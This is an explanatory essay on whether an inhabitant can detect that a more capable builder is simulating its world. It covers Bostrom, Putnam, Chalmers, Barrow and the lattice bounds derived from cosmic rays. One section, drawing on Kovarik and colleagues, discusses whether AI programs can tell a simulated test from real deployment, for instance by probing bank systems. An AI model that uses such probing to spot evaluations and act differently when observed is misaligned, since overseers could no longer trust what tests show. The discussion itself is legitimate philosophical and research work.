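# Can an agent detect that it is being simulated by a more capable builder?

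## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that our world is the output of a computer program that someone else is running. Most writing about it concerns how likely the claim is to be true. A narrower question is whether anyone inside such a world could find out, even if its builder is cleverer than the inhabitants, has more computing power and can read their minds. Some writers hold that a capable enough builder can always hide the simulation, and others that any builder with limited resources leaves traces. Some think that an inhabitant of an unsimulated world could recognise that it is not simulated. Others think that a reasoner weaker than the builder cannot settle the matter, because the doubt extends to its own reasoning.

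In the case of one agent and one builder, the builder designs a program and runs it on a machine. The program computes the agent's surroundings, including what it sees when it turns its head and what happens when it drops a stone. The program may also compute the agent's mind, or the agent may have a brain outside the simulation, with the machine sending signals to its nerves. In both cases the agent is a simulated agent. It can look, measure, build instruments, remember and reason, but it cannot check its situation from outside the simulation.

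A second agent could have the same memories and apparent surroundings but live in an unsimulated world, one that no builder is computing. The two worlds are indistinguishable if no test available to the agents gives different results in the two worlds more often than chance. A test that does has detected an artefact, an observable feature that exists because of how the machine computes the world. A glitch is an artefact that breaks the world's usual regularities, such as a stone that once falls upwards. Many artefacts would not be glitches. For example, a slight graininess of space that was the same everywhere and always would look to the inhabitants like a law of nature.

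### What the builder has more of

The phrase "more capable" covers three different advantages a builder may have over the agent. The first is computing power, the number of operations the builder's machine can carry out. The second is intelligence, which lets the builder foresee what the agent will think to check. The third is access, meaning that the builder may be able to read or change what reaches the agent's senses, and perhaps its memories and thoughts.

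The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, gives his imagined builders all of these. Their physics might allow far more powerful computers than ours does. They would presumably be a superintelligent civilisation with a very long time to perfect its methods. Since the inhabitants' brains are part of the program, the builders could read every sensory neuron and every inner state.

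In other cases, a builder has one advantage without the others. A programmer who tests a chess engine has complete access to its memory, but may be using an ordinary laptop and plays much worse chess than the engine does. A builder with an enormous machine but no view of the agent's mind would have to simulate correctly everything the agent might conceivably look at. So the claim that no agent can detect a superior builder's simulation may hold for superior access and fail for superior computing power, and anyone who makes it has to say which advantage they mean.

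### What would count as finding out

"Detect" is also ambiguous. It can mean proof, where the agent's reasoning rules out every alternative. It can mean evidence, where the agent observes something that ought to make it more or less confident that a builder is simulating it. Or it can mean a test with known rates of hits (reporting a simulation when there is one) and false alarms (reporting one when there is none). To know those rates, someone must have tried the test in both simulated and unsimulated worlds, knowing which was which. Humans can't do this for their own universe, because they have only one and don't know which kind it is, but people who run software agents can make as many worlds of known kind as they like.

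Bostrom's example of an observation that would show we live in a simulation is a window that pops up in front of you with a message saying so and an offer of more information. This would be very strong evidence but not quite proof, since a hallucination or an elaborate prank might look the same. The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is. It is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true.

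Suppose a shop keeps two crates of light bulbs. In the old crate 20 bulbs in 100 are faulty, in the new crate 5 in 100. An assistant brings out one bulb and cannot remember which crate it came from. If the bulb is faulty, the likelihood ratio in favour of the old crate is 20/5, or 4. The rule for using it is

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio.

If the two crates were equally likely at the start (odds of 1 to 1), a failed bulb makes the odds 4 to 1 for the old crate, a probability of 80%. A working bulb is also evidence, but weak evidence. The ratio is then 80/95, about 0.84, which lowers the probability of the old crate from 50% to about 46%.

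The likelihood ratio of an observation is its probability if the agent is in a simulation divided by its probability if the agent is not. For a test with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, a positive result has a ratio of 9. An observation with a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and if the two kinds of world are indistinguishable, every observation has a ratio of 1. An observation is proof if it is impossible under one of the two hypotheses. The first probability is the hard one for an agent inside a simulation to estimate, because it depends on what a builder would do, including whether the builder would bother to hide.

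The rule also distinguishes how confident an agent is that it is simulated from how strong its evidence is. Discussions of simulation often merge the two. An agent can be almost sure that it lives in a simulation without having detected anything, because the odds were high before it looked. It can also find good evidence and remain doubtful. If it starts from odds of one to a million, an observation with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 only raises them to one to a thousand.

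### Descartes's demon and Bostrom's trilemma

The best-known older scenario comes from René Descartes's *Meditations* of 1641, in which he supposed that a malicious demon "of the utmost power and cunning", in the translation quoted in Philopedia's *Brain in a Vat*, devotes all his energies to deceiving him. There is no physical world, only a mind without a body and a spirit that causes its every experience. Sceptics use the story to argue that we know very little. They reason that if you knew you had a body, you could work out that no demon is deceiving you about it, and since you cannot know that, you do not know you have a body. Wright (1992), in *On Putnam's Proof That We Are Not Brains-in-a-Vat*, reports the usual view that modern philosophers merely changed the example when they replaced the demon with a computer wired to a brain. The change matters a good deal for detection, because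 the demon's powers are unexplained, a complaint that also appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism*. He has no machine, no resource limits and no method that could leave an artefact, and every likelihood ratio is 1 by stipulation.

Bostrom's simulation argument, which he published in 2003, has a different purpose. Its conclusion is a trilemma, a claim that at least one of three things is true:

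1. Humanity will very probably die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, with the technology to simulate whole populations of its ancestors.
2. Civilisations that reach that stage hardly ever run such simulations in significant numbers.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

If many civilisations reach the stage and run many simulations, then simulated people with experiences like ours far outnumber unsimulated ones, and a person who cannot tell which group she belongs to should conclude that she is probably simulated. Bostrom does not claim to know which of the three possibilities is true. He gives the third a "substantial probability" but no figure.

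In terms of the rule above, the trilemma concerns the odds beforehand and leaves open whether an agent could then learn more by looking around. Bostrom discusses a parallel argument that an advanced civilisation terraformed our planet, meaning that it made the planet habitable and seeded it with life. He writes that the parallel is exact only if we assume that civilisations cannot directly detect whether their planet has such a history. The simulation argument likewise assumes that people cannot tell whether they are simulated. If somebody found a reliable test for simulation and it came out negative, she could leave out of her count every simulated person for whom it would have come out positive, and simulated people might then be a small fraction of those left.

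Bostrom does allow for indirect evidence. If we discovered a hazard that destroys practically every advanced civilisation, the first possibility would become more likely and the third less likely. Such a discovery is evidence about whether builders are likely to exist. It doesn't depend on finding an artefact, so an agent could make it even in a perfectly concealed simulation.

### Which copy am I, or what is my world?

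An agent may know for certain that somebody is simulating agents exactly like it, yet not know whether it is one of the simulated agents. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes such a case. Two AI programs play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. Before they choose, a device shows them a simulation of the same two programs facing the same choice. The simulated programs have the device too, so they first watch a simulation of their own, and so on. At each level there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device doesn't run another simulation, so the chain eventually ends. Only the original pair's choices have real consequences.

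Each program knows all of this but not which level it is on. This is called self-locating uncertainty, which means not knowing which of several agents with the same evidence one is. If *p* is the probability that the device runs another simulation, a program about to choose should believe that it is *n* levels below the real game with probability *pⁿ*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.99, the probability that it is at the top (*n* = 0) is 1%, so it should be 99% confident that it is in a simulation, however many simulations it has just watched. The program calculates this from the rules, without detecting anything. Philosophers disagree about how to assign such probabilities, but two of the three general methods that Kovarik and colleagues consider give this answer.

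Kovarik and colleagues point out that a person who asks whether the whole world is a simulation is in a different position from the program. The program has a complete picture of how things work and lacks only its own place in it. If we learned that we were in a simulation, our picture of the world would change drastically, and we would still want to know who was running it, why, and what their world was like. Bostrom treats our question somewhat like the program's, by counting simulated and unsimulated people and asking which of them we are. But the program can get its numbers from the rules of the game, whereas we have to base ours on guesses about future technology.

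Software agents also differ from humans in what we know about detection. A software agent receives its world as a stream of bits, and whoever runs it can in principle send the same bits from a simulation as from the real task. Kovarik and colleagues argue that we therefore know indistinguishable simulations are possible for some simple agents, but nobody knows whether they are possible for humans.

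### Putnam's argument that the doubt refutes itself

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that an extreme version of the worry can be refuted without any experiment. In this version, as Thorpe and Wright state it in *Putnam's Proof Revisited*, you have always been and always will be a brain in a vat of nutrients, a supercomputer supplies your experiences, and nothing else exists or ever has. They reduce Putnam's reply to two premises. The first is that if you were such a brain, you could not refer to brains in vats, and the second is that you can refer to them. The conclusion is that you are not such a brain.

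The first premise rests on the view that what a word refers to depends partly on what its speakers have had contact with. Putnam argued for this by imagining a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. When people there use the word "water", they are talking about XYZ, even if nothing inside their heads differs from what is inside ours. A lifelong vat brain has had no contact with vats, so its word "vat" must refer to something else. Putnam suggested some candidates: the vats that appear in its experience, the electrical impulses behind those experiences, or the features of the program behind the impulses. On the first reading, "I am a brain in a vat" is false when the brain thinks it, because the program shows it a body walking about in the open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content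 Externalism* records Anthony Brueckner's suggestion that the sentence is also false if "vat" refers to program features, because the brain is not one program feature located inside another.

If this argument works, it is detection by proof, and the builder could not prevent it with any amount of computing power, intelligence or access. Many philosophers suspect that it begs the question. A brain in a vat could also think "my word 'vat' refers to vats", and in its own language that would be true. To know that *my* word refers to real vats, it seems I must already know that I am not in one. Thorpe and Wright reply that anyone who raises the worry must understand it, and by the first premise only people outside the scenario can. They concede that this falls short of proof, because showing that a person cannot coherently entertain a worry does not give her a reason to think the scenario false.

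The more damaging reply here is that the argument covers few cases. Suppose someone moved your brain to a vat last night. Your words would keep their old meanings, at least for a while, so "I have hands" would be false and "I am a brain in a vat" would be true. Some philosophers, including Putnam, rule this out by pointing to the current state of medicine. That may be reasonable, but it replaces the proof with ordinary evidence, which a builder could have supplied.

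Putnam's argument also doesn't apply to agents who are only partly cut off from the outside world. Philosophers usually allow that a speaker can have contact with a thing through the people who passed on the language. Putnam ruled this out by supposing that the vat and its machinery arose by cosmic coincidence, with no builder. If a builder gave a simulated agent the builder's own language, the agent's word "vat" would seem to mean what it means to the builder.

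Thomas Nagel objected that even a sound version of the argument only changes how the sceptic must state her doubt. Instead of "perhaps I am a brain in a vat", she has to say that perhaps "I cannot even think the truth of what I am", because she lacks the concepts. This would limit an agent's ability to describe its situation more than its ability to detect it. An agent with no word for the machine could still find that a measurement repeatedly gives a result its physics can't explain.

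## The view that a capable builder can always hide the simulation

An agent can only make such a measurement if the builder lets it. In Bostrom's view, simulators who wanted to keep the truth from us would have little trouble doing so. He reasons that simulating conscious, humanlike inhabitants would require extremely advanced technology, and that a builder with that technology should also be able to keep the inhabitants from noticing mistakes in the simulation.

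Bostrom supports this view with a list of practical methods. A short mathematical argument leads to the same conclusion, because an agent that receives the same inputs in a simulated world as in an unsimulated one cannot tell which it is in. The mathematics is certain, but it assumes identical inputs, which a real builder might be unable to provide.

### Bostrom's means of concealment

In Bostrom's account, the simulation only has to look real to the people inside it. The builder therefore doesn't need to compute every atom in the universe, and can leave out most things that are very small or very far away until somebody looks at them. Video games already use this technique, called rendering on demand. A graphics engine typically draws only what a player's character can see, and some games generate the landscape as the player walks into it, so the player never reaches an edge.

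Suppose a biologist puts a drop of pond water under a microscope. Until then, the program may have stored only the drop's size, colour and temperature. When she looks, it has to generate microbes that fit what she knows about ponds, what she saw in the same pond last week and what a colleague will see in the same drop an hour later. The builder avoids computing things that nobody observes, but has to keep track of everything that anybody has observed. In Bostrom's account, a superintelligent AI would do this, filling in details during the run and fixing any inconsistencies.

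*Can We Prove the World Isn’t a Simulation?*, a Nautilus excerpt from the philosopher David Chalmers' book *Reality+*, gives an example of builders failing to hide a simulation. In the 1999 film *The Thirteenth Floor*, the builders have simulated only Southern California. When the hero tries to drive to Nevada, he finds signs saying the road is closed, and when he drives on, the mountains turn into thin green lines. A more capable builder would have simulated Nevada before he got there.

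A builder that fills in microscopic detail only when someone looks needs to know in advance that they will look. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom supposes that the builder has enough computing power to track the detailed beliefs of every human brain at all times, so it can see that someone is about to examine the microscopic world and fill in the detail first. He adds in the FAQ that access to people's sensory neurons and mental states might let the builder anticipate a shift of gaze or attention. This method requires the brains to be part of the program. A builder that sends signals to a biological brain in a vat would need some other way of reading it.

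Scientists learn about very small and very distant things mostly through instruments, so a builder can compute a believable number for a detector's display instead of computing the physics inside the detector. Bostrom suggests that the simulators could manipulate measurement readings and data files wherever they needed to, which is one reason he thinks experiments designed to expose a simulation would probably fail. A believable temperature is easy to make up, but if the instrument is a computer and its output is the answer to a hard problem that other people can check, the builder may have to solve the problem.

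Some faults may still get through. The builder could try to stop a small fault from having visible large-scale effects, and if somebody noticed it anyway, the builder could edit that person's brain to remove the memory. This could become a big job, and it grows the longer the builder waits. If three people see a stone fall upwards, one of them may film it and phone her sister. The builder would then have to change four people's memories, the film, and anything the four have since said or done because of it.

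Rewinding avoids the need to make anyone forget the stone. The builder periodically saves a copy of the program's entire state, and after a fault it loads a copy from before the fault and runs the program again. In the run that continues, nobody saw the stone. The builder must change something before restarting, because a program without any randomness would go from the same state to the same fault. Rewinding also works only on simulated brains. If the witness is a biological brain wired to the machine, she will still remember the stone after the builder restores the machine's memory.

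Bostrom compares simulations with dreams to show how little it might take to stop people noticing that they are simulated. Dreams are full of absurdities, yet our brains usually keep us from realising that we are dreaming, without any help from technology. Dreamers also have years of waking life to compare their dreams with, whereas a simulated person may have known only the simulation.

Dreams show that a mind can overlook obvious anomalies. But a dreamer is a poor observer. She doesn't write down measurements or ask a colleague to repeat them, and when she wakes up she often sees at once that the dream made no sense. So dreams support the claim that a builder can hide faults by dulling or altering the observer's mind, but they are much weaker evidence that a builder could fool an alert physicist without interfering with her mind.

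### The argument from identical inputs

The mathematical argument doesn't depend on how the builder hides the simulation. Any test the agent uses must rely on its inputs, which are everything it ever sees, hears or reads from an instrument. These inputs can be treated as one long stream. Let *P* be the probability distribution over possible streams if the agent is simulated, and *Q* the distribution if it is not.

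A test picks out a set of streams, *A*, for which the agent will report a simulation. Its hit rate, *P*(*A*), is the probability of getting one of those streams in a simulated world, and its false-alarm rate, *Q*(*A*), is the probability of getting one in an unsimulated world. If *P* and *Q* are the same distribution, the two rates are equal for every *A*. A test that correctly reports 90% of simulations will also report a simulation in 90% of unsimulated worlds. More intelligence doesn't help the agent, because a smarter agent can only choose a different *A*, for which the rates are still equal.

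What an agent sees depends on what it does, so to hide the simulation, the builder has to match the distribution of observations in the simulated world to that in the real one for every course of action open to the agent, including every experiment it might think of. The agent's mind also has to work the same way in both worlds. If the builder's machine computed the agent's mind and made it slightly worse at arithmetic, the agent might reach a different conclusion from the same inputs.

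Real simulations may come close to matching without matching exactly. Mathematicians measure the mismatch between two distributions by their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of outcomes:

*d*(*P*, *Q*) = max over all sets *A* of |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)| = ½ × the sum over all outcomes *x* of |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|.

The value of *d* ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when no outcome is possible under both. A test's hit rate minus its false-alarm rate equals *P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*) for some *A*, so this difference cannot exceed *d*.

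Suppose an agent with a radiation counter notes how many clicks it hears in a minute, and the simulation gets the frequencies slightly wrong.

| Clicks in one minute | Unsimulated world | Simulated world | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
| One | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Two or more | 20% | 25% | 5 points |

The differences add up to 10 percentage points, and the total variation distance is half of that, or 0.05. The best test is to report a simulation after two or more clicks. It has a hit rate of 25% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, and this 5-point difference is the largest any test can achieve. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 25/20, or 1.25, which is very weak evidence.

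However, the agent can keep listening. If the minutes are independent of each other, then in 1,000 minutes it should expect about 200 minutes with two or more clicks in the unsimulated world and about 250 in the simulation. If it reports a simulation whenever it counts 225 or more, it will catch about 97% of simulations and raise a false alarm about 3% of the time. The distance grows from 0.05 for one minute to over 0.9 for the whole record. A builder who wants to stay hidden therefore has to keep the distance small for everything the agent will ever observe, taken together, and not just for each observation.

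The builder regains some of this advantage because the agent needs to know both columns of the table. Someone who has lived all her life in the simulation has only ever observed the 25% figure, and she would naturally assume that is how radiation behaves. The distance is the best result any test could achieve for someone who knew both distributions. An agent inside the simulation can approach it only if it has a theory that predicts 20% and reasons to trust that theory over the counter's readings.

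### Donations and bank accounts

Kovarik and colleagues separate two objections to the idea that a simulation could be indistinguishable from reality. The first is that this is impossible in principle, for instance because no simulated agent could be conscious and an agent can tell that it is conscious. They find this unconvincing for AI agents, since an AI agent runs on a computer in the same way and can receive the same bits in either case. The second objection, which they take seriously, is that indistinguishability is impossible in practice, because a sufficiently capable agent could always expose the simulation with a randomly chosen experiment. They count this as a practical objection even if the difficulty turns out to have deep theoretical causes.

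Kovarik and colleagues give an example where the simulation works. Alice and Bob are each willing to give a lot of money to a charity, but only if the other does too. They authorise Cecile, whom they both trust, to donate up to $100,000 on behalf of each of them, and each sends her a computer program. The program's only input is a list of the donations made in earlier simulated rounds, and its only output is a number between 0 and 100,000. Cecile runs the programs against each other in a chain of nested simulations and pays out whatever the top-level pair decides. Kovarik and colleagues are confident that no program could detect whether its output moves real money, provided Cecile's set-up has no flaw, such as a security hole that gives a program extra information.

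Kovarik and colleagues then change the example so that Alice's and Bob's programs have to make the donations themselves from their owners' online bank accounts. Each program can see everything the account gives it access to, so Cecile would have to build a convincing replica of the banks' systems. A program could look through old transactions, or move a small sum and see what happens. Kovarik and colleagues find it plausible that the difficulty of fooling an agent rises sharply with how much the agent interacts with the real world. They also expect it to depend on how actively the agent tries to find out whether it is in a simulation. They suggest asking, for a given task, whether some agent is advanced enough to do the task but still simple enough to be fooled by a simulation of it.

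Their game with nested simulations shows how a single difference in inputs can let players work out whether they are real. In a simpler version, the real players have a device that shows them one simulation of themselves before they choose, but the simulated players have no device and see nothing. Players who see a simulation therefore know for certain that they are real. No input is possible in both positions, so the total variation distance is 1, and the real players go back to betraying each other. The full game avoids this by giving the simulated players the device as well.

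In the version that hides the simulation, with a 1% chance of refusal at each level, a player about to choose should give 1% credence to being the unsimulated one. Nothing the player sees can change that, because the inputs are identical. However, the real players' device sets off 99 simulations on average in this version, whereas the version that players could detect needed one.

### Perfect and imperfect simulations

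The mathematical argument covers what Chalmers calls perfect simulations, which follow all the laws of physics faithfully, but not imperfect ones, which allow approximations and exceptions. In the Nautilus interview *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers* (2022), he explains that things in a perfect simulation evolve just as they would in the corresponding physical world. Perfect simulations are therefore, "almost by definition", indistinguishable from the realities they simulate. An imperfect simulation might be detectable if our physics turned out to be only approximately true.

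Chalmers concludes that nobody can prove that she is not in a simulation, because any evidence she produced could itself be simulated. For example, a program could reproduce the forest around you down to the last bit of light that reaches your eyes, and your brain would react exactly as it does to a real forest. Your cat is a biological system, and Chalmers thinks a good enough program could probably simulate those too.

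Chalmers (2022), in *Reality+*, holds that we could, however, confirm in principle that we *are* in a virtual world, for example if the simulators revealed themselves and showed us how it works. They might turn the Sydney Harbour Bridge upside down in mid-air or show us the program's source code. That would probably convince him, but like Bostrom's pop-up message, it would not be proof. Neo, the hero of *The Matrix*, takes a red pill, wakes up in a pod and concludes that his old life was the simulation, but for all he knows, his old life was real and the pill put him into a simulation.

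All the evidence in these examples comes from a builder who has decided to reveal itself. A builder who runs a perfect simulation and stays silent cannot be detected. This is the strongest form of the view, and it is correct for perfect simulations because Chalmers defines them as ones whose inputs match those of the unsimulated world, which leaves no difference for a test to find. The definition does not show that any builder could make one.

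### Could a builder make a perfect simulation?

The builder's universe may be too small to simulate ours perfectly. Chalmers doubts that a finite universe could simulate a copy of itself, and instead pictures complex universes simulating simpler ones. A universe with a trillion bits of complexity, for example, might run several with a billion bits each. A perfect simulation of our universe would then need a builder whose own universe is larger or more complex than ours, which excludes our own descendants living in this one. We can't rule out such a builder, but this is a much stronger assumption than that the builder is a technologically advanced version of us.

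The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has asked how exactly a perfect duplicate of a brain would have to reproduce the timing of its neurons. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, concedes that a perfect simulation would plausibly have to go down to fundamental physics, and that it is questionable whether any machine could simulate continuous quantities with infinite precision. But he says his argument doesn't require a perfect simulation. Brains are noisy, so they can't rely on exact timing, and if a simulated neuron fires a femtosecond late, noise could easily have caused the same delay in a real brain. The builder therefore only needs to match the timing to within the range of that noise.

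The total variation distance shows how strong this reply is. Suppose a neuron's firing time varies randomly with a standard deviation of one millisecond, and the simulation makes it fire one femtosecond (a trillionth of a millisecond) late. The distance between the two distributions of firing times is then about 4 in 10 trillion. An observer would need to time about 10²⁴ firings to notice the delay by averaging.

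Godfrey-Smith (2025) answers that he never said the simulation hypothesis requires perfect simulations of actual people. He was criticising claims about perfect simulations that Chalmers himself uses as premises. The exchange is mostly about whether simulated brains could have human experiences, but it also matters for detection. A builder can fill a world with simulated people using approximate, humanlike brains. One argument holds that these people cannot detect the simulation because their inputs are identical to those in an unsimulated world. For that to be true, the builder has to match everything they could measure, including the readings of instruments far more precise than a neuron. If Chalmers gives up perfection to make simulations feasible, he can no longer say that they are indistinguishable by definition.

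Bostrom's own reasoning further weakens the mathematical argument. He thinks that even if fully detailed simulations are possible, we are unlikely to be in one, because a builder could use the same resources to run a far larger number of simplified ones. So if we are simulated, our simulation is probably imperfect and depends on the concealment methods to stay hidden. Whether those methods would always work is an open engineering question, and nobody has tested them on a simulated world with people in it.

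The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggested that a builder might simulate a single city and fake everything beyond it. Anyone who left would cease to exist and later reappear with false memories of a trip. Chalmers argues that producing those memories would require simulating much more than the city. If he returns to New York with detailed memories of San Francisco, something must have worked out what he would have seen there. If he remembers a long video call with Schwitzgebel in California, something must have produced Schwitzgebel's half of the conversation. A crude model would be easy to detect, so the builder would need something close to a full simulation of Schwitzgebel. Schwitzgebel also talks about his own friends and appears on other people's screens, so the builder would have to simulate those people too, and soon billions of others.

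This is the difficulty with the bank account on a larger scale. It is a problem for builders who want to economise, and its severity depends greatly on what they are simulating. Chalmers accepts that a fairly isolated population from an earlier century might have been manageable. He also thinks we may be unable to rule out a "tiny" simulation, such as one person alone in a room for a few minutes with only a vague sense of having a past. The simulation might end the moment she tried to remember something specific or contact the outside world. It would be easy to hide because she would have no time to test anything.

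A builder could use cruder models if it also adjusted the inhabitants' perceptions, memories or reasoning whenever they were about to notice something. Chalmers calls this mind control and sets it aside as a separate worry. Code is probably easier to alter than brains, so a simulation may make mind control easier, but somebody who could rewrite your memories could deceive you in an unsimulated world too. The same point applies to Bostrom's suggestion that the builder edit the brains of witnesses. If a builder can reliably find and remove every suspicion before the agent acts on it, the agent will never detect the simulation, however bad it is. But this success depends on access to the agent's mind, which an enormous computer alone would not provide. The simulation would still be full of faults for anyone whose mind the builder failed to reach.

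### Would it want to?

Bostrom's claim that the simulators could easily stop us from finding out applies only if they want to. He reports one reason they might, from the philosopher Preston Greene. If the builders run the simulation to learn how unsimulated civilisations develop, it loses value once the inhabitants discover the truth, because they will then behave differently from the people they are meant to represent. This gives the builders a motive to hide the simulation, but the same motive might lead them to shut it down after a discovery instead of editing or rewinding anything. In that case the inhabitants would have detected the simulation, if only briefly.

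Other builders might not care about hiding the simulation. Chalmers remarks that our simulator "might just be a teenage hacker in the next universe up". Someone who runs simulations for fun may not bother to fix the mountains, and may enjoy watching the inhabitants argue about them. A builder testing the effects of different laws of physics might never look at the inhabitants, and so would have no reason to hide anything from them. An agent estimating how likely its builder is to leave artefacts therefore has to guess at the builder's purposes as well as its powers.

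## The view that a builder with limited resources leaves traces

Physicists who think we might detect a simulation from inside usually start from the premise that a builder, whatever its purposes, has limited computing power. Computing our world in full would take an enormous amount of computing power, so the builder takes shortcuts, and a shortcut gives slightly different results from the physics it replaces. Someone who measures precisely enough should find the difference.

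Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020) argue in *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation* that a builder would need to do more than supply the roughly 100 million bits a second that our senses take in. The builder would also have to compute which bits to supply, and a small output can be hard to compute. Chess, for example, is hard to solve even though a game has only three possible results.

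The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder objects to the idea that a builder can simply leave out small details. *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis* (Neukart, Indset et al., 2022) reports that she compares the builder's task with climate modelling. Climate models work on scales of tens of kilometres, but smaller processes affect the weather on larger scales, so modellers have to approximate them. They get the approximations about right only because they can check the results against real observations. A builder whose own world has our physics could check its shortcuts in the same way, but one who invented our physics would have to run the detailed version somewhere to learn what the shortcuts should give.

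However, a shortage of computing power leaves a trace only if it changes what happens in the simulated world. If the machine slows down, everything in that world slows down together, including the clocks and the inhabitants' thoughts. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard point out that nobody inside could notice.

### Glitches, patches and drifting constants

In *Living in a Simulated Universe*, the cosmologist John Barrow describes what the inhabitants of a simulation might see, starting with a comparison to film animation. Disney animates light on a lake using rules of thumb instead of calculating how each ray scatters from the water. The result looks right as long as nobody looks too closely. A builder making a world for entertainment would have the same reason to take shortcuts, but the world's inhabitants might look more closely than a cinema audience does.

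Barrow thinks that even a builder who tried to follow the laws of nature would probably not know them fully. The simulation could run well for a long time while small errors accumulated, but it would eventually break down unless the builder kept correcting it. The laws of nature would occasionally seem to the inhabitants to fail, and astronomers might find that supposed constants were slowly changing.

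Barrow also expects sudden jumps, because the builder would probably use error-correcting codes, which store extra information that lets a machine find and repair corrupted data. He reasons that a correction would occasionally alter the state of the world, or its laws, in a way its scientists could not explain.

This prediction depends on when the correction happens. Suppose the machine stores every bit three times and uses the majority value. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong is about three in a trillion. The machine repairs nearly all the errors before they affect anything, so the inhabitants see no jump. They would see one only if a wrong value affected events before the machine replaced it. A builder can make jumps rarer by storing more copies, so Barrow's jumps are a sign of a builder who skimped on error correction or did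 it late.

Drifting constants are poor evidence of a simulation for a different reason. Barrow co-authored a 2001 paper that reported evidence that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, has changed over cosmic history. But physicists have proposed theories in which constants change in an unsimulated world. Barrow also doesn't say how large or how fast the drift should be, so if astronomers find none, he can always suppose that it is too small to detect.

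### A universe computed on a grid

*Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (Beane, Davoudi and Savage, 2012) gives figures by assuming that the builder uses a method physicists already use to calculate the strong nuclear force, which binds protons and atomic nuclei together. These physicists' programs replace continuous space and time with a lattice, a regular grid of points, and compute what happens only at those points. In one project, the points were between 0.045 and 0.18 femtometres apart and the simulated region was at most 5.8 femtometres wide. A femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres, roughly the size of a proton.

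The amount of computation these calculations require is roughly proportional to *L*⁵/*b*⁶, where *L* is the width of the region and *b* is the grid spacing, so halving the spacing multiplies it by 64. A builder who used this method would have a strong incentive to make the grid no finer than necessary. Beane and colleagues assume that the grid is cubic and that the builder uses the version of the method that requires the least computation, without the refinements that physicists have since added.

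A grid limits how much energy a particle can have. On a row of points, the shortest possible wave goes up at one point and down at the next, so its wavelength is twice the spacing. In quantum physics, a particle with more momentum has a shorter wavelength, so a minimum wavelength means a maximum momentum and, on a grid, a maximum energy. This maximum energy is about 1/*b* in the units particle physicists use, where *b* is the spacing. A spacing of one femtometre gives about 0.2 GeV (a GeV is a billion electronvolts), and halving the spacing doubles the maximum.

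The maximum also depends on the direction of travel. For a particle without mass, such as a photon, the energy *E* on the grid follows from

sinh²(*bE*/2) = sin²(*bk*₁/2) + sin²(*bk*₂/2) + sin²(*bk*₃/2),

where *k*₁, *k*₂ and *k*₃ are the particle's momentum along the three axes of the grid. None of the terms on the right can exceed 1. If the particle moves along one axis, only one term is above zero, and the energy can reach at most 1.76/*b*. If it moves along the long diagonal of the grid's cubes, all three terms contribute and the energy can reach 2.63/*b*. In physics as we know it, no direction is special, a property called rotational symmetry. A cubic grid breaks it.

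At low energies the effect almost disappears, because the formula reduces to *E*² = *k*₁² + *k*₂² + *k*₃², which gives the same energy in every direction. For a particle with a momentum of 0.01/*b*, the energies along the axis and along the diagonal differ by about three parts in a million. Physicists looking for the grid therefore need the most energetic particles they can find.

Cosmic rays are mostly protons and heavier nuclei that reach the Earth from space. Physicists expect their energy to have a limit even without a simulation grid. Space is full of faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, and a proton with enough energy reacts with this radiation and loses some of it. This limit is called the GZK cutoff, after Greisen, Zatsepin and Kuzmin, and detectors record a fall in the number of cosmic rays near the expected energy.

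If the grid were coarse enough, it would cap the energy of cosmic rays at a lower level than the radiation does. The most energetic rays would then arrive unevenly from different parts of the sky, in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. If the grid were much finer, the radiation would keep protons below the energies at which the grid has a visible effect, and the pattern would be hidden.

Beane and colleagues get their bound by setting the grid's energy limit equal to the GZK cutoff. This gives a spacing of about 10⁻¹² femtometres, which corresponds to an energy of about 10¹¹ GeV. A coarser grid would not allow cosmic rays as energetic as those detectors have recorded. Beane and colleagues put the cutoff at about 6 × 10²⁰ electronvolts, whereas *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of other civilisations' technology, gives about 5 × 10¹⁹. The lower figure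 would loosen the bound by roughly a factor of ten.

Even so, the builder's grid would have to be around a hundred billion times finer than the 0.1-femtometre grid typical of physicists' calculations. By the scaling rule above, simulating a region of the same size would take about 10⁶⁶ times as much computation. This bound on the grid spacing comes from the energies of cosmic rays. Looking for the cubic pattern in their directions is a separate test.

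Beane and colleagues also considered the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. The kind of grid that takes the least computation would slightly change how strongly the muon responds to a magnetic field. At the time, the measured value differed from the predicted one by 3.6 standard deviations. A grid with an energy limit of about 3.6 × 10⁷ GeV would have explained the gap, but other measurements ruled out a grid that coarse. Comparing two independent measurements of the fine-structure constant showed that the limit had to be at least 4 × 10⁸ GeV, and evidence from cosmic rays raised that minimum to 10¹¹ GeV.

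### Would a capable builder use a grid?

Bostrom sees little reason to think superintelligent builders would use such a crude technique. He notes that physicists routinely refine their own lattice calculations to remove such artefacts. Beane and colleagues agree that probably only the earliest simulations of a universe would lack these refinements.

This reply works better against the muon test than against the cosmic-ray test. The refinements can remove the grid's main effect on the muon, but any grid imposes a limit on energy. Beane and colleagues treat this limit as an exception to their remark that the remaining effects easily escape measurement. The builder would need a finer grid to hide it, which takes more computation.

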